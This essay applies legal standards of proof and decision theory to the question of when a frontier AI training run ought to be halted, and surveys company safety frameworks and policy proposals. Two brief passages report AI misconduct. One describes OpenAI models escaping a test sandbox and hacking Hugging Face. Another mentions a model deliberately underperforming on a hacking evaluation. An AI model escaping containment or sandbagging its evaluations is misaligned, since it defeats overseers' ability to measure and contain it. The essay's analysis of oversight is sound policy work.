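# How much proof should it take to halt an AI training run when a missed danger could be catastrophic?

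## The halt decision and the two ways it can go wrong

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. Its developer creates it in a training run, which uses many thousands of chips for months, and tests it during the run for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network without human guidance. The results are rarely conclusive. A model may solve only some of the tasks that a professional attacker can solve, or it may do badly but leave it unclear whether a more skilled tester would have got better results. Someone then has to decide whether to continue the run. At present that is nearly always the company itself, though a regulator or an international body set up by treaty could do it.

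A halt trigger is a rule that fixes part of this decision in advance. It stops or restricts the run once the decision-maker makes a specified finding about the model, for example that it can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. The finding is about whether the model has the dangerous capability, or soon will if training continues, which nobody can observe directly. There are two possible facts and two possible choices, so there are four possible outcomes.

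| | Dangerous capability present | Dangerous capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| The run stops | Correct halt: the developer pays for a delay and gains time to contain the danger | Needless halt (false positive): the developer pays for a delay that buys no safety |
| The run continues | Miss (false negative): the danger persists and may grow | Correct continuation: the work proceeds safely |

Suppose twenty runs return the same ambiguous result, and four of them have the dangerous capability. A regulator who halts all twenty stops sixteen needlessly, while one who lets them all continue misses the four. Changing the threshold for halting only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the regulator needs a better test that can distinguish the four from the sixteen, but must decide whether to halt the runs before that test is ready.

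The two errors also affect different people. A needless halt loses the developer money and perhaps its lead over rivals, and everyone else goes without whatever the model would have done for them in the meantime. A miss does harm only if somebody steals or misuses the model, or the model acts on its ability, before anyone notices the mistake. This can happen even if the model is never released. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) in which the company was testing them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

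### The vocabulary of proof

Courts face a similar choice, since a judge must convict or acquit without having seen the crime, and lawyers have developed terms for it that also apply well to halting a training run.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a finding counts as established. Most civil cases in common-law countries use the balance of probabilities, which a claim meets if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be true. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally refuse to put a number on that standard, but commentators usually place it above 90 per cent. In the example of the twenty runs, the chance that any given run is dangerous is 20 per cent, which meets neither standard.

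The burden of proof, which is separate from the standard of proof, determines who loses when the evidence falls short. In a criminal trial the prosecutor bears it, so the accused is acquitted if reasonable doubt remains. In a halt decision it can lie with those who want to stop, who must then show danger, or with those who want to continue, who must then show safety. Because test results are often inconclusive, who bears the burden can matter as much as how high the standard is.

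Most of the evidence comes from capability evaluations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses them. The company's researchers write tasks that stand in for the abilities a malicious user would need, decide at what level of ability misuse becomes possible, and translate that level into a score. A result below that score supports an "inability case", an argument that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. The weakness, as the paper acknowledges, is that a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers did.

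How much a score proves also depends on the prior, the probability of danger that the decision-maker assigned before seeing the score. A middling result is probably noise if the model is small and its predecessors showed no sign of the dangerous ability, but it is a warning if the model is much larger and its predecessor only just missed the threshold.

A figure such as 20 per cent is also only as reliable as the inquiry behind it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI companies. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company chooses to provide, while at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.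 These levels are the closest thing in AI policy to the law's graded standards, but they grade how far to trust a finding and don't specify how probable the danger must be before anyone stops a run.

### What the companies have promised

Rules for when to halt a training run exist mainly as company policy. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve developers published frontier safety frameworks, documents that set out how they identify and contain catastrophic risks. These frameworks usually set a capability threshold and a level of safeguards that must be in place if a model reaches it. A developer that cannot put those safeguards in place should pause until it can. Halting a run therefore requires finding both that the model is dangerous and that the safeguards are inadequate, and the evidence can be strong for one and weak for the other.

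Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve documents against 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18. On the criterion that covers pausing, no company got more than half marks, and most lacked a clear and binding commitment to stop. The four that did reach 50 per cent each left a gap:

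- OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its critical capability thresholds, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.
- Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, with weaker language about deployment.
- Meta committed to stopping if its mitigations failed, but only where a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's equally dangerous model could switch the trigger off.
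- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Stelling and colleagues found no company that expressed the risk it would tolerate as a severity combined with a probability, though several gave the severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Neither company says how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped. The capability thresholds are mostly vague as well ("meaningful uplift" is a typical phrase), though OpenAI gives a measurable one for AI that improves AI: progress equal to a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Although the documents describe the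 dangers that worry each company, an outsider could not predict from them what evidence would make it halt.

The scores rate published text, and Stelling and colleagues concede that a company may do more or less in private than it promises. Two of the four companies that scored best on pausing have also changed their text or begun to. Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause commitments from its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the February 2026 version and published a long explanation. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

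Both companies have slowed down anyway. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves to its next stage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of a run, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. Nobody made a finding about a model, so no trigger was met and no standard of proof applied. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait, which requires no evidence, before it uses a new model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model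 by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders published a more ambitious idea, industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The first limit would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests locating the limits with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει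 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

### Governments and treaties

The EU and California give the company frameworks some legal weight. Under the EU's AI Act, developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that obliges them to submit a framework to the AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. In both places the company still writes its own trigger. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would instead ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill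 to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. An official would still have to decide what counts as superintelligence, but would not weigh the danger of each run.

No international agreement with a halt trigger appears to be in force as of early December 2026, and the main negotiation under way does not seem to be about one. The United States and China agreed in September to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the plans for it before the leaders' November summit in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct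 channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

After the summit, Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the outcome more broadly, but Bessent's account is more specific, and a rule about military use does not cover training. On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A shared halt trigger would be such regulation. Still, a trigger would need an incident channel and common testing methods, because two governments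 that measure capability differently cannot make the same finding.

Researchers outside government have gone further. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary group argue for a worldwide "hardwired pause", in which states would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models but allow chips that can only run approved models. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, because a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and would have to pass them off as serving ordinary customers. This standing halt would require no proof that a particular model is dangerous, so disputes would be about whether someone is secretly training a frontier model.

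### "We cannot rule it out" and "it has crossed the threshold"

A safety team could tell its board either "we cannot rule out that the model has the capability" or "it has crossed the threshold". A trigger for halting training could use either wording, but the first would require much less evidence.

A team that says "It has crossed the threshold" is stating the danger as a fact. To say this honestly, the team must at least think the capability is more likely present than absent, and many teams would want to be surer. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the run.

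"We cannot rule it out" is harder to define. Taken literally, it is true of almost any capable model, because no finite set of tests excludes every possibility. A trigger that used it literally would halt nearly every run. In practice it means the team tried to make an inability case and could not reach the confidence it wanted. If that confidence is 95 per cent, the phrase applies whenever the probability of danger is above 5 per cent. It therefore sets a low standard of proof for halting and puts the burden on whoever wants to continue. Between 5 and 50 per cent, the two triggers lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence, as they do for the twenty ambiguous runs, at 20 per cent.

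On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported "preliminary evidence" that its model Astra "may meet" the Critical cybersecurity threshold, the top level in its framework. On 1 September it placed Astra at that level, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). For the two weeks in between, Astra would have fallen under a rule that required only "may meet" but not under one that required "meets".

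The two wordings also have different effects when evidence is missing. If the team drops its most thorough evaluation to save time, a halt becomes less likely under a "crossed" trigger, which requires evidence of danger, and more likely under a "cannot rule out" trigger, which halts training unless there is evidence of safety. This is a strong reason to prefer "cannot rule out" wherever the company being judged also runs the tests. The objection is that reassuring results become rarer as models improve. Once a model does well on every test short of the real thing, its developer can rule out very little, and the trigger may stay on permanently, even for harmless models.

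Shah and colleagues offer an argument that seems to favour the low standard. They write that developers face an "evidence dilemma" with severe harms, because they have to prepare before there is clear evidence of the capabilities behind the harm. But they are talking about research and safeguards. Preparing an unnecessary safeguard wastes some effort, while stopping a run needlessly may waste far more, so evidence that justifies preparing a safeguard may not be enough to justify stopping a run.

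The International Court of Justice requires more convincing proof when one state brings a graver charge against another. A finding that an AI model could cause a catastrophe is about as grave as findings get, so by analogy it might seem to need especially strong proof. The question is whether a graver danger should require more proof before a training run is halted, or less.

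## Deriving the threshold from the costs of the two errors

The proof required for a halt should depend on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless halt. Halting all twenty ambiguous runs would mean sixteen needless halts, while continuing them all would mean four missed dangers. If a missed danger is four times as bad as a needless halt, the two options are equally bad. If it is worse than that, the regulator should halt all twenty, even though each has only a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous.

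### Kaplan's rule

In 1968 John Kaplan, a law professor at Stanford, gave this comparison a general algebraic form in an article about juries. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had earlier written that a court should ask whether citizens had more to fear from the conviction of an innocent defendant or from the further crimes that would follow if it released a guilty one. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow quotes the passage in *Burden of Proof* (2012).

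Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, Dg the cost of acquitting a guilty person and Di the cost of convicting an innocent one. Kaplan called these costs disutilities, and they can include anything that makes the outcome bad. If the jury acquits, it has made a mistake only if the defendant is guilty, so the expected cost of acquitting is P × Dg. If it convicts, it has made a mistake only if the defendant is innocent, so the expected cost of convicting is (1 − P) × Di. The jury should convict when acquitting has the higher expected cost:

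P × Dg > (1 − P) × Di

Dividing both sides by (1 − P) × Dg gives P/(1 − P) > Di/Dg. In words, the odds of guilt must exceed the cost of a wrongful conviction divided by the cost of a wrongful acquittal. Solving for P gives:

P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

For a training run, a miss corresponds to a wrongful acquittal and a needless halt to a wrongful conviction. If L is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a needless halt, the halt threshold p* is 1/(1 + L). Because p* depends only on this ratio, it does not change if both errors become ten times as costly.

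*Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the article, addresses the objection that a jury should try to find the truth, not minimise the harm from its mistakes. Its answer is that a jury can always be wrong, in either of two ways, so it has to decide how many mistakes of one kind it will accept to avoid one of the other. Choosing a cut-off of 50 per cent is also such a decision, because it sets L at 1, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

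The formula can be checked against the maxim of William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, L is one tenth and the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. In a survey that Kaplow cites, US federal judges asked to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a percentage gave an average of 90.28. This match supports the formula less than it appears to, because Blackstone was counting errors, whereas Kaplan's ratio compares how bad they are. The same threshold can produce very different numbers of each error depending on who comes to trial and how good the evidence is.

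Nothing in the derivation requires the mistake of acting to be the worse one. If a miss is the worse mistake, the same formula gives a threshold below 50 per cent:

| Cost of a miss compared with a needless halt (L) | Halt threshold (p*) | Mix of runs at exactly that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as costly (Blackstone) | 91% | 10 dangerous for each harmless one |
| Equally costly | 50% | 1 dangerous for each harmless one |
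| 10 times as costly | 9.1% | 10 harmless for each dangerous one |
| 100 times as costly | About 1% | 100 harmless for each dangerous one |
| 10,000 times as costly | About 0.01% | 10,000 harmless for each dangerous one |

The last column shows why the low figures are less strange than they look. Of eleven runs that each have a 9.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, about one will be. Halting all eleven means ten needless halts. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless halt, those ten halts are together as bad as the one miss. When L is large, p* is roughly 1/L, so overestimating L by a factor of ten makes the threshold about ten times too low.

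Thresholds like these are normal outside the criminal courts. The MIT lecturer asks what standard a school should apply before it turns down a job applicant who may be a child molester, and few schools would wait until the suspicion was more likely true than not. The lecturer explains that a criminal court can wait for stronger proof because nobody else is punished when a jury acquits for lack of evidence, whereas the victim bears the loss when a civil court refuses to award damages for an injury. A halt decision resembles the civil case because the public bears the harm if the run continues and the model is dangerous, so continuing is no more neutral than halting.

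Kaplan thought the threshold should vary between trials, since the costs of the two errors depend on the crime and even on the defendant. By the same reasoning, a developer needs a different threshold for each danger, because L is very different for a model that might help make a pandemic virus than for one that might help with petty fraud.

### Adapting the rule to a halt

Kaplan's formula charges nothing for a correct verdict. A correct halt does cost something, because the chips stand idle and the release slips whether or not the danger turns out to be real. So let K be the cost of a halt in either case, and let A be the harm that the halt would avert if the capability is present. A is an expected value, which already allows for the chance that nobody ever misuses the model. If the developer halts, it pays K for certain. If it continues, the expected harm is p × A, where p is the probability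 that the capability is present. Halting is the cheaper choice when p × A > K, which makes the threshold:

p* = K/A

This is the same rule as 1/(1 + L). A needless halt costs K. A miss costs A but saves the K that a correct halt would have cost, so it is worse than a correct halt by A − K. L is therefore (A − K)/K, or A/K − 1, which makes 1/(1 + L) equal to K/A.

Consider an example with invented figures. A halt costs $2 billion and would avert $50 billion of expected harm if the capability is present, so the four outcomes cost:

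| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Continue | $50 billion | Nothing |

A miss costs $48 billion more than a correct halt, and a needless halt costs $2 billion, so L is 24 and p* is 1/25, or 4 per cent. K/A is 2/50, which is also 4 per cent.

At these figures, halting all twenty runs would cost $40 billion and continuing them all would cost $200 billion in expected harm, so halting is cheaper by $160 billion. Counting only errors gives the same difference, since sixteen needless halts cost $32 billion and four misses cost $192 billion.

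The cost of a miss is A minus K, because a developer who doesn't halt saves the cost of halting. Forgetting to subtract K makes little difference in the example, where it makes L 25 and p* 3.8 per cent instead of 4. If a halt cost $20 billion, however, the correct threshold would be 40 per cent and the same mistake would give 29. If a halt costs more than the harm it would avert, p* is above 100 per cent, and the developer should continue even when the danger is certain.

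The formula also shows what any consistently applied trigger implies about the cost of a halt relative to the harm it would avert, even if the developer has never estimated either. Someone who halts only when a model "has crossed the threshold", in the weak sense that danger is more likely than not, is using a p* of 50 per cent. That is right only if a halt costs half as much as the harm it would avert, which for a $2 billion halt means $4 billion of harm. Someone who halts whenever they cannot rule out the danger with 95 per cent confidence is using a p* of 5 per cent, which implies averted harm of $40 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If a $2 billion halt would avert $200 billion, the threshold is 1 per cent, and the company would have to be 99 per cent sure that the capability was absent before it continued.

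### Why all four outcomes need a value

Maths on Trial (2011), a blog about mathematics in the courtroom, describes a fuller model in which the person deciding the case scores all four outcomes of a trial from 0 to 1. Convicting the guilty scores 1 and convicting the innocent scores 0, so the expected score of a conviction is P, the probability of guilt. Acquitting an innocent person scores highly but perhaps not 1, because the real culprit may still be free and commit more crimes. Suppose this outcome scores 0.9 and acquitting a guilty person scores 0.5. Acquitting then has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.4P, and conviction is better once P is above 64 per cent. If acquitting the guilty scores 0.8 instead, the threshold rises to 82 per cent.

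In a footnote to *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow observes that such models depend on only two quantities: how much better halting is than continuing when the danger is real, and how much better continuing is than halting when it is not. Kaplan therefore needed only two costs, but calculating each difference still requires valuing both outcomes. A halt that uncovers a real danger, for instance, will probably last longer than a false alarm. If in the example a correct halt costs $6 billion and a needless one still costs $2 billion, a miss is only $44 billion worse than a correct halt, and p* rises to about 4.3 per cent. If a correct halt also warns other developers who are about to make the same mistake, it is worth more than the harm it averts directly, and p* falls.

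In *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* (2009), Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, and Harry Saunders found that after half a century of debate, legal scholars still disagreed about the relative values of the four outcomes of a criminal trial, and even about which equations to use. They blame part of the confusion on scholars treating Blackstone's ratio of errors as a ratio of values. They also say there is no theoretical basis for the widespread belief that any sensible set of values must lead to a very high standard of proof. Plausible scores can easily produce a lower standard, such as the 64 per cent above. Laudan and Saunders were fairly optimistic that scholars could agree on more, and suggested better ways to find out what values people hold.

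Laudan later used Kaplan's rule to argue for a lower standard of proof when the defendant is a serial felon, because releasing a guilty one does more harm. He proposed clear and convincing evidence, which he put at around 70 per cent. In *Comment on Laudan* (2018), the economist Roger Koppl objected that a jury that knows the defendant's record may start with a high prior probability of guilt. If that prior is above 70 per cent, the jury will convict even when the rest of the evidence points slightly towards innocence.

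A 4 per cent halt threshold has the same feature. If a developer's prior is 10 per cent, the run halts unless the tests bring the probability below 4 per cent. Applied to a defendant, such a rule would come close to conviction on reputation, and Koppl is right to be uneasy about it. But a training run has no right to a fair trial, and the developer can lift the halt as soon as better test results come back. People will still disagree about how to weigh deaths against delayed benefits, but they don't have to settle how bad it is to punish an innocent person, which is the hardest value to set in a criminal case.

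Koppl also objected that making past felons easier to convict gives the police more reason to blame them for unsolved crimes, so the standard of proof changes who ends up in court.

### Kaplow's challenge

Kaplow's theory rests on incentives of this kind, and it undermines Kaplan's rule for most of what courts do. Kaplan takes the defendant as given and asks how likely it is that this person did it. Kaplow thinks the purpose of liability is to influence what people do before anyone goes to court. When a court demands less evidence, it is more likely to punish people who do harmful things, which deters some of them. It is also more likely to punish people who do harmless things that look similar, which discourages some of them too, an effect lawyers call chilling. At the best threshold, a small further reduction would do as much harm through chilling as good through deterrence.

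He works out each side in three steps: how much the expected penalty rises, how many people are close enough to the margin to change their minds, and what society gains or loses each time one of them does. In his example, lowering the threshold raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who stood to gain between 100 and 110, or about 105 on average. If the act does 300 of harm, society gains about 195 each time someone is deterred. The same change raises the expected penalty for harmless acts from 10 to 12, and the people it deters lose about 11 each. On these figures, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as it deters fewer than about eighteen harmless acts for each harmful one.

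This calculation does not use the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. Kaplow concludes that the best threshold could correspond to any probability of guilt. For example, in the extreme case where the law deters every harmful act, everyone who comes to court is innocent. A judge who went by the probability of guilt would acquit them all, and the deterrence would then disappear. Kaplow also shows that demanding more evidence can increase the number of wrongful findings, because more people then do harmless things that look suspicious and more of them end up in court.

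If halting a run were like imposing liability, p* = K/A would be the wrong rule. A regulator would have to set the threshold by predicting how developers would change their plans in response, and the probability that a given model is dangerous would not be the deciding factor.

### Decisions about future conduct

Late in *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow also considers decisions to permit or forbid something that has not happened yet, such as those on zoning permits, medical licences, drug approvals and company mergers. The truth about the individual case matters directly here, because a harmful activity will cause harm if the authority permits it. The right method is the one a doctor uses to decide on treatment, weighing how likely the illness is against what the treatment would do for a sick patient and for a healthy one.

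Kaplow states the rule in a later paper, *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013). The authority should forbid an activity if the probability that it is harmful, times the gain from forbidding a harmful one, exceeds the probability that it is harmless, times the loss from forbidding a harmless one. The gain is the harm avoided minus any benefit the activity would have brought. For a training run, the gain is A − K and the loss is K, so the authority should halt the run if the odds of danger exceed K/(A − K), or equivalently if p exceeds K/A. This is Kaplan's rule, which Kaplow rejects for liability but derives here for regulation.

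His examples show how far the threshold can move in either direction. In one, a patient has a 20 per cent chance of an illness, the test gives no information, and treating a healthy patient loses a hundredth of what treating a sick one gains. The threshold is about 1 per cent, so the doctor should treat. In another, an activity is 80 per cent likely to be harmful, but forbidding a harmless activity loses a hundred times what forbidding a harmful one gains. The threshold is 99 per cent, so even evidence that raised the probability of harm to nearly 98 per cent would not be enough. He adds that a regulator may be right to refuse a licence to a nuclear power plant because of a small probability of disaster.

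A halt belongs in this second group of decisions. It stops something that would otherwise happen, and the developer need not have done anything wrong. The question is what the model can do or will soon be able to do, and the harm depends on the answer. But some assumptions of Kaplow's simple version do not hold for a training run.

He assumes that the harm does not depend on how strong the evidence is. With AI models it probably does, because a model that only just worries its testers is likely to be less dangerous than one that shows signs of danger on every test. He corrects for this in a footnote by using the harm expected from cases at the threshold. If a dangerous model with borderline results would cause only $20 billion of harm that a halt could avert, the threshold for borderline results is 10 per cent, not 4. A developer who uses the average harm from all dangerous models, including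 the worst, will halt borderline runs too readily.

He also assumes that a prohibition works perfectly. If a halted developer can quietly move the run to another country, or a rival soon trains an equally dangerous model, a halt averts less harm, so A is smaller and p* is higher.

The most important complication is that halts, like penalties, affect behaviour in advance. Kaplow calls these mixed cases and gives the example of drug approval, where the standard affects which drugs companies try to develop. He recommends adding up both sets of benefits and both sets of costs, then comparing the totals. A developer who knows about a halt trigger may build safeguards earlier and so never need to halt, but may also give up a harmless project. Suppose that each correct halt in the running example led other developers to take precautions worth $10 billion. The gain from a correct halt would rise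 from $48 billion to $58 billion, and the threshold would fall to 3.3 per cent. If instead each needless halt deterred other developers from $1 billion of useful work, the threshold would rise to 5.9 per cent. These adjustments are crude, and Kaplow warns that the real quantities are hard to measure. But the adjustments would have to be many times larger to bring the threshold close to 50 per cent, so K/A still works as a first estimate.

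In this setting Kaplow also treats the legal default as unimportant, since it matters only when the two sides are exactly equal. That seems to conflict with the point that the burden of proof often decides a case when test results are missing, but the prior explains the difference. If a developer runs no tests, the probability of danger stays at the prior, and the cost comparison uses that number. With a threshold of 4 per cent, the run halts for lack of evidence if the prior is 20 per cent and continues if it is 1 per cent. Someone still has to set the prior, and a developer allowed to set it can recover most of the advantage it would have had if the burden of proof lay on the other side.

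### Whether proof is a number at all

Everything so far assumes that a decision-maker can attach a probability to the danger. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two scholars of evidence law, think this is a mistake about what proof is. On their view, which they call relative plausibility, jurors compare the stories that the two sides offer to explain the evidence rather than calculate probabilities. In a civil case the more plausible story wins, while in a criminal case the jury convicts if there is a plausible story of guilt and no plausible story of innocence. *The Declining Utility* (Allen, 2018) cites Allen and Pardo's joint paper *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* for a thorough discussion of competing theories.

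The theory deals with a puzzle that troubles the probability view. Suppose a claimant has to prove two unrelated facts and shows that each is 60 per cent likely. Each meets the civil standard, yet the chance that both are true is 36 per cent. Jurors who compare whole stories never have to multiply these probabilities. The puzzle also applies to company frameworks, where a halt usually requires both a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards. If the probability that both conditions hold must exceed 50 per cent, two independent findings of 60 per cent would not trigger a halt. At a threshold of 4 per cent the problem rarely matters, because 36 per cent is far above it.

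Relative plausibility also describes fairly well how a safety team works. If a model does badly on a hard hacking test, it may lack the skill, the testers may have failed to bring the skill out, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. The team reads the transcripts and asks which explanation fits best. But picking the best explanation isn't enough for deciding whether to halt. Suppose the team, if pressed, would put the three explanations at 60, 25 and 15 per cent. The best is that the model lacks the skill, yet there is a 40 per cent chance that it has it, which is ten times the threshold in the example. Adapting the criminal version would help, by letting the run continue only if there is no plausible explanation on which the model is dangerous. The team would then have to decide how unlikely an explanation must be before it stops counting as plausible, and a sensible answer depends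 on how much harm a miss would do.

A footnote in *Burden of Proof* contains an argument that can serve as a reply to Allen and Pardo, although Kaplow did not aim it at them. In a set of cases that are identical except for the probability of danger, a consistent decision-maker who halts one must also halt every case with a higher probability. Likewise, a consistent decision-maker who lets one continue must also continue every case with a lower probability. Further decisions narrow the gap between the highest probability allowed to continue and the lowest one halted, until there is a single cut-off. Anyone without a cut-off would sometimes halt the safer of two otherwise identical runs and continue the more dangerous one. So a consistent board has a p*, even if it has never written one down, and outsiders can estimate it. If the board continued a run that it thought 3 per cent likely to be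 dangerous and halted a similar one at 8 per cent, its p* lies between those figures. If halting costs $2 billion, the board values the averted harm at between $25 billion and $67 billion.

This reply shows that a decision-maker who refuses to name a number still has a cut-off. It does not prove that anyone can measure the probability accurately, because it starts from cases that already have probabilities, and Allen and Pardo could answer that real cases don't come with them.

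The most famous attack on numbers in court, Laurence Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), accepts that the mathematics is valid but objects to using it at trial. Tribe was answering a proposal that jurors use a formula to combine statistical evidence, such as a palm print on a knife. He argued that factors that are easy to quantify would crowd out the others. When he included possibilities that are harder to quantify, such as a frame-up, in one of the proposal's examples, the probability fell from 77 to 47 per cent, below the civil standard. He concluded that quantifying only part of a case could cause more mistakes than quantifying none of it. He also pointed out that a very high probability that the defendant used the knife does not show whether he meant to kill.

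Both points carry over to halts. A lab can work out what idle chips cost, but nobody has a price for a pandemic that hasn't happened, so K will usually be known more precisely than A and can easily get more attention than it deserves. A precise score for how many hacking tasks a model solves also doesn't measure what a determined attacker could do with the model. Both are reasons to put rough numbers on everything, including what is hard to count, with wide ranges where necessary.

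Tribe's other worries were about what a number would do to the public meaning of a trial. He thought that asking jurors to estimate guilt at the start would damage the presumption of innocence, which he saw as a way of showing respect for the accused. A training run has no such claim to respect. He also feared that a court convicting someone at an announced 95 per cent would be admitting to a 5 per cent doubt that it might have reduced. This worry does apply to decisions about halting a run, and more strongly than it does to trials. A company that published the threshold in the example would be telling the public that it was prepared to continue a run with a 3 per cent chance of having a dangerous capability, which would have an expected cost of $50 billion if present.

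## Does gravity raise or lower the standard?

In the running example, where a halt costs $2 billion and would avert $50 billion of expected harm, a developer should stop at a 4 per cent chance of danger, and the threshold falls further as the possible harm grows. The International Court of Justice seems to reason the other way round. It demands more convincing proof for graver charges, and for genocide it wants near-certainty. A regulator who stops a training run at 4 per cent can look reckless by comparison.

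### Three meanings of gravity

Much of this conflict comes from using one word for three things.

Gravity is how much harm follows if a real danger goes unnoticed. It is part of A in the formula, so greater gravity lowers the threshold.

The gravity of the charge is how serious it is to be found responsible, and therefore how much damage a wrongful finding does. A halt can do this kind of damage on top of the idle chips, for instance if it brands the developer a criminal. Let F be that extra cost, which arises only when the finding is false. A correct halt still gains A − K, but a needless one now loses K + F, so the threshold becomes:

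p* = (K + F)/(A + F)

When F is zero, this is K/A again. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold rises with F:

| Extra cost of a wrongful finding (F) | Halt threshold (p*) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| $10 billion | 20% |
| $46 billion | 50% |
| $910 billion | 95% |

In this example, a standard of 50 per cent makes sense only if a wrongful finding would do almost as much harm as a halt would prevent.

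The third meaning is a claim about frequency, that grave acts are rare and a court should therefore hesitate to believe that one has happened. If they are rare, the prior probability is lower and it takes stronger evidence to reach any given probability, but the threshold doesn't change. With a threshold of 4 per cent and a prior of 1 per cent, the evidence must multiply the odds of danger by about four to justify a halt. With a prior of 0.1 per cent, it must multiply them by about forty.

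Lawyers often confuse how serious an allegation is with how unlikely it is. Amanda Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University, gives a common version of the argument in a footnote: more serious allegations require a higher probability because the events are less likely to have taken place. But an unlikely event already needs stronger evidence to reach the same probability. A judge who accounts for rarity in the prior and then also raises the threshold counts the rarity twice.

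### Why the World Court asks for more

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys around the town of Srebrenica. Bosnia had already sued Serbia (then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia) for genocide in 1993, and the International Court of Justice gave its judgment in 2007. Bosnia argued that the standard of proof should be the balance of probabilities, because the case concerned the breach of a treaty, not a crime. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt.

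The Court's view was much closer to Serbia's. It held that charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive", a rule it traced to its 1949 judgment on the mining of British warships off Albania. It applied the same standard to whether the killers had acted on Serbia's behalf. For the lesser claim that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty "appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". It found that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide, but that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia committed it or was an accomplice.

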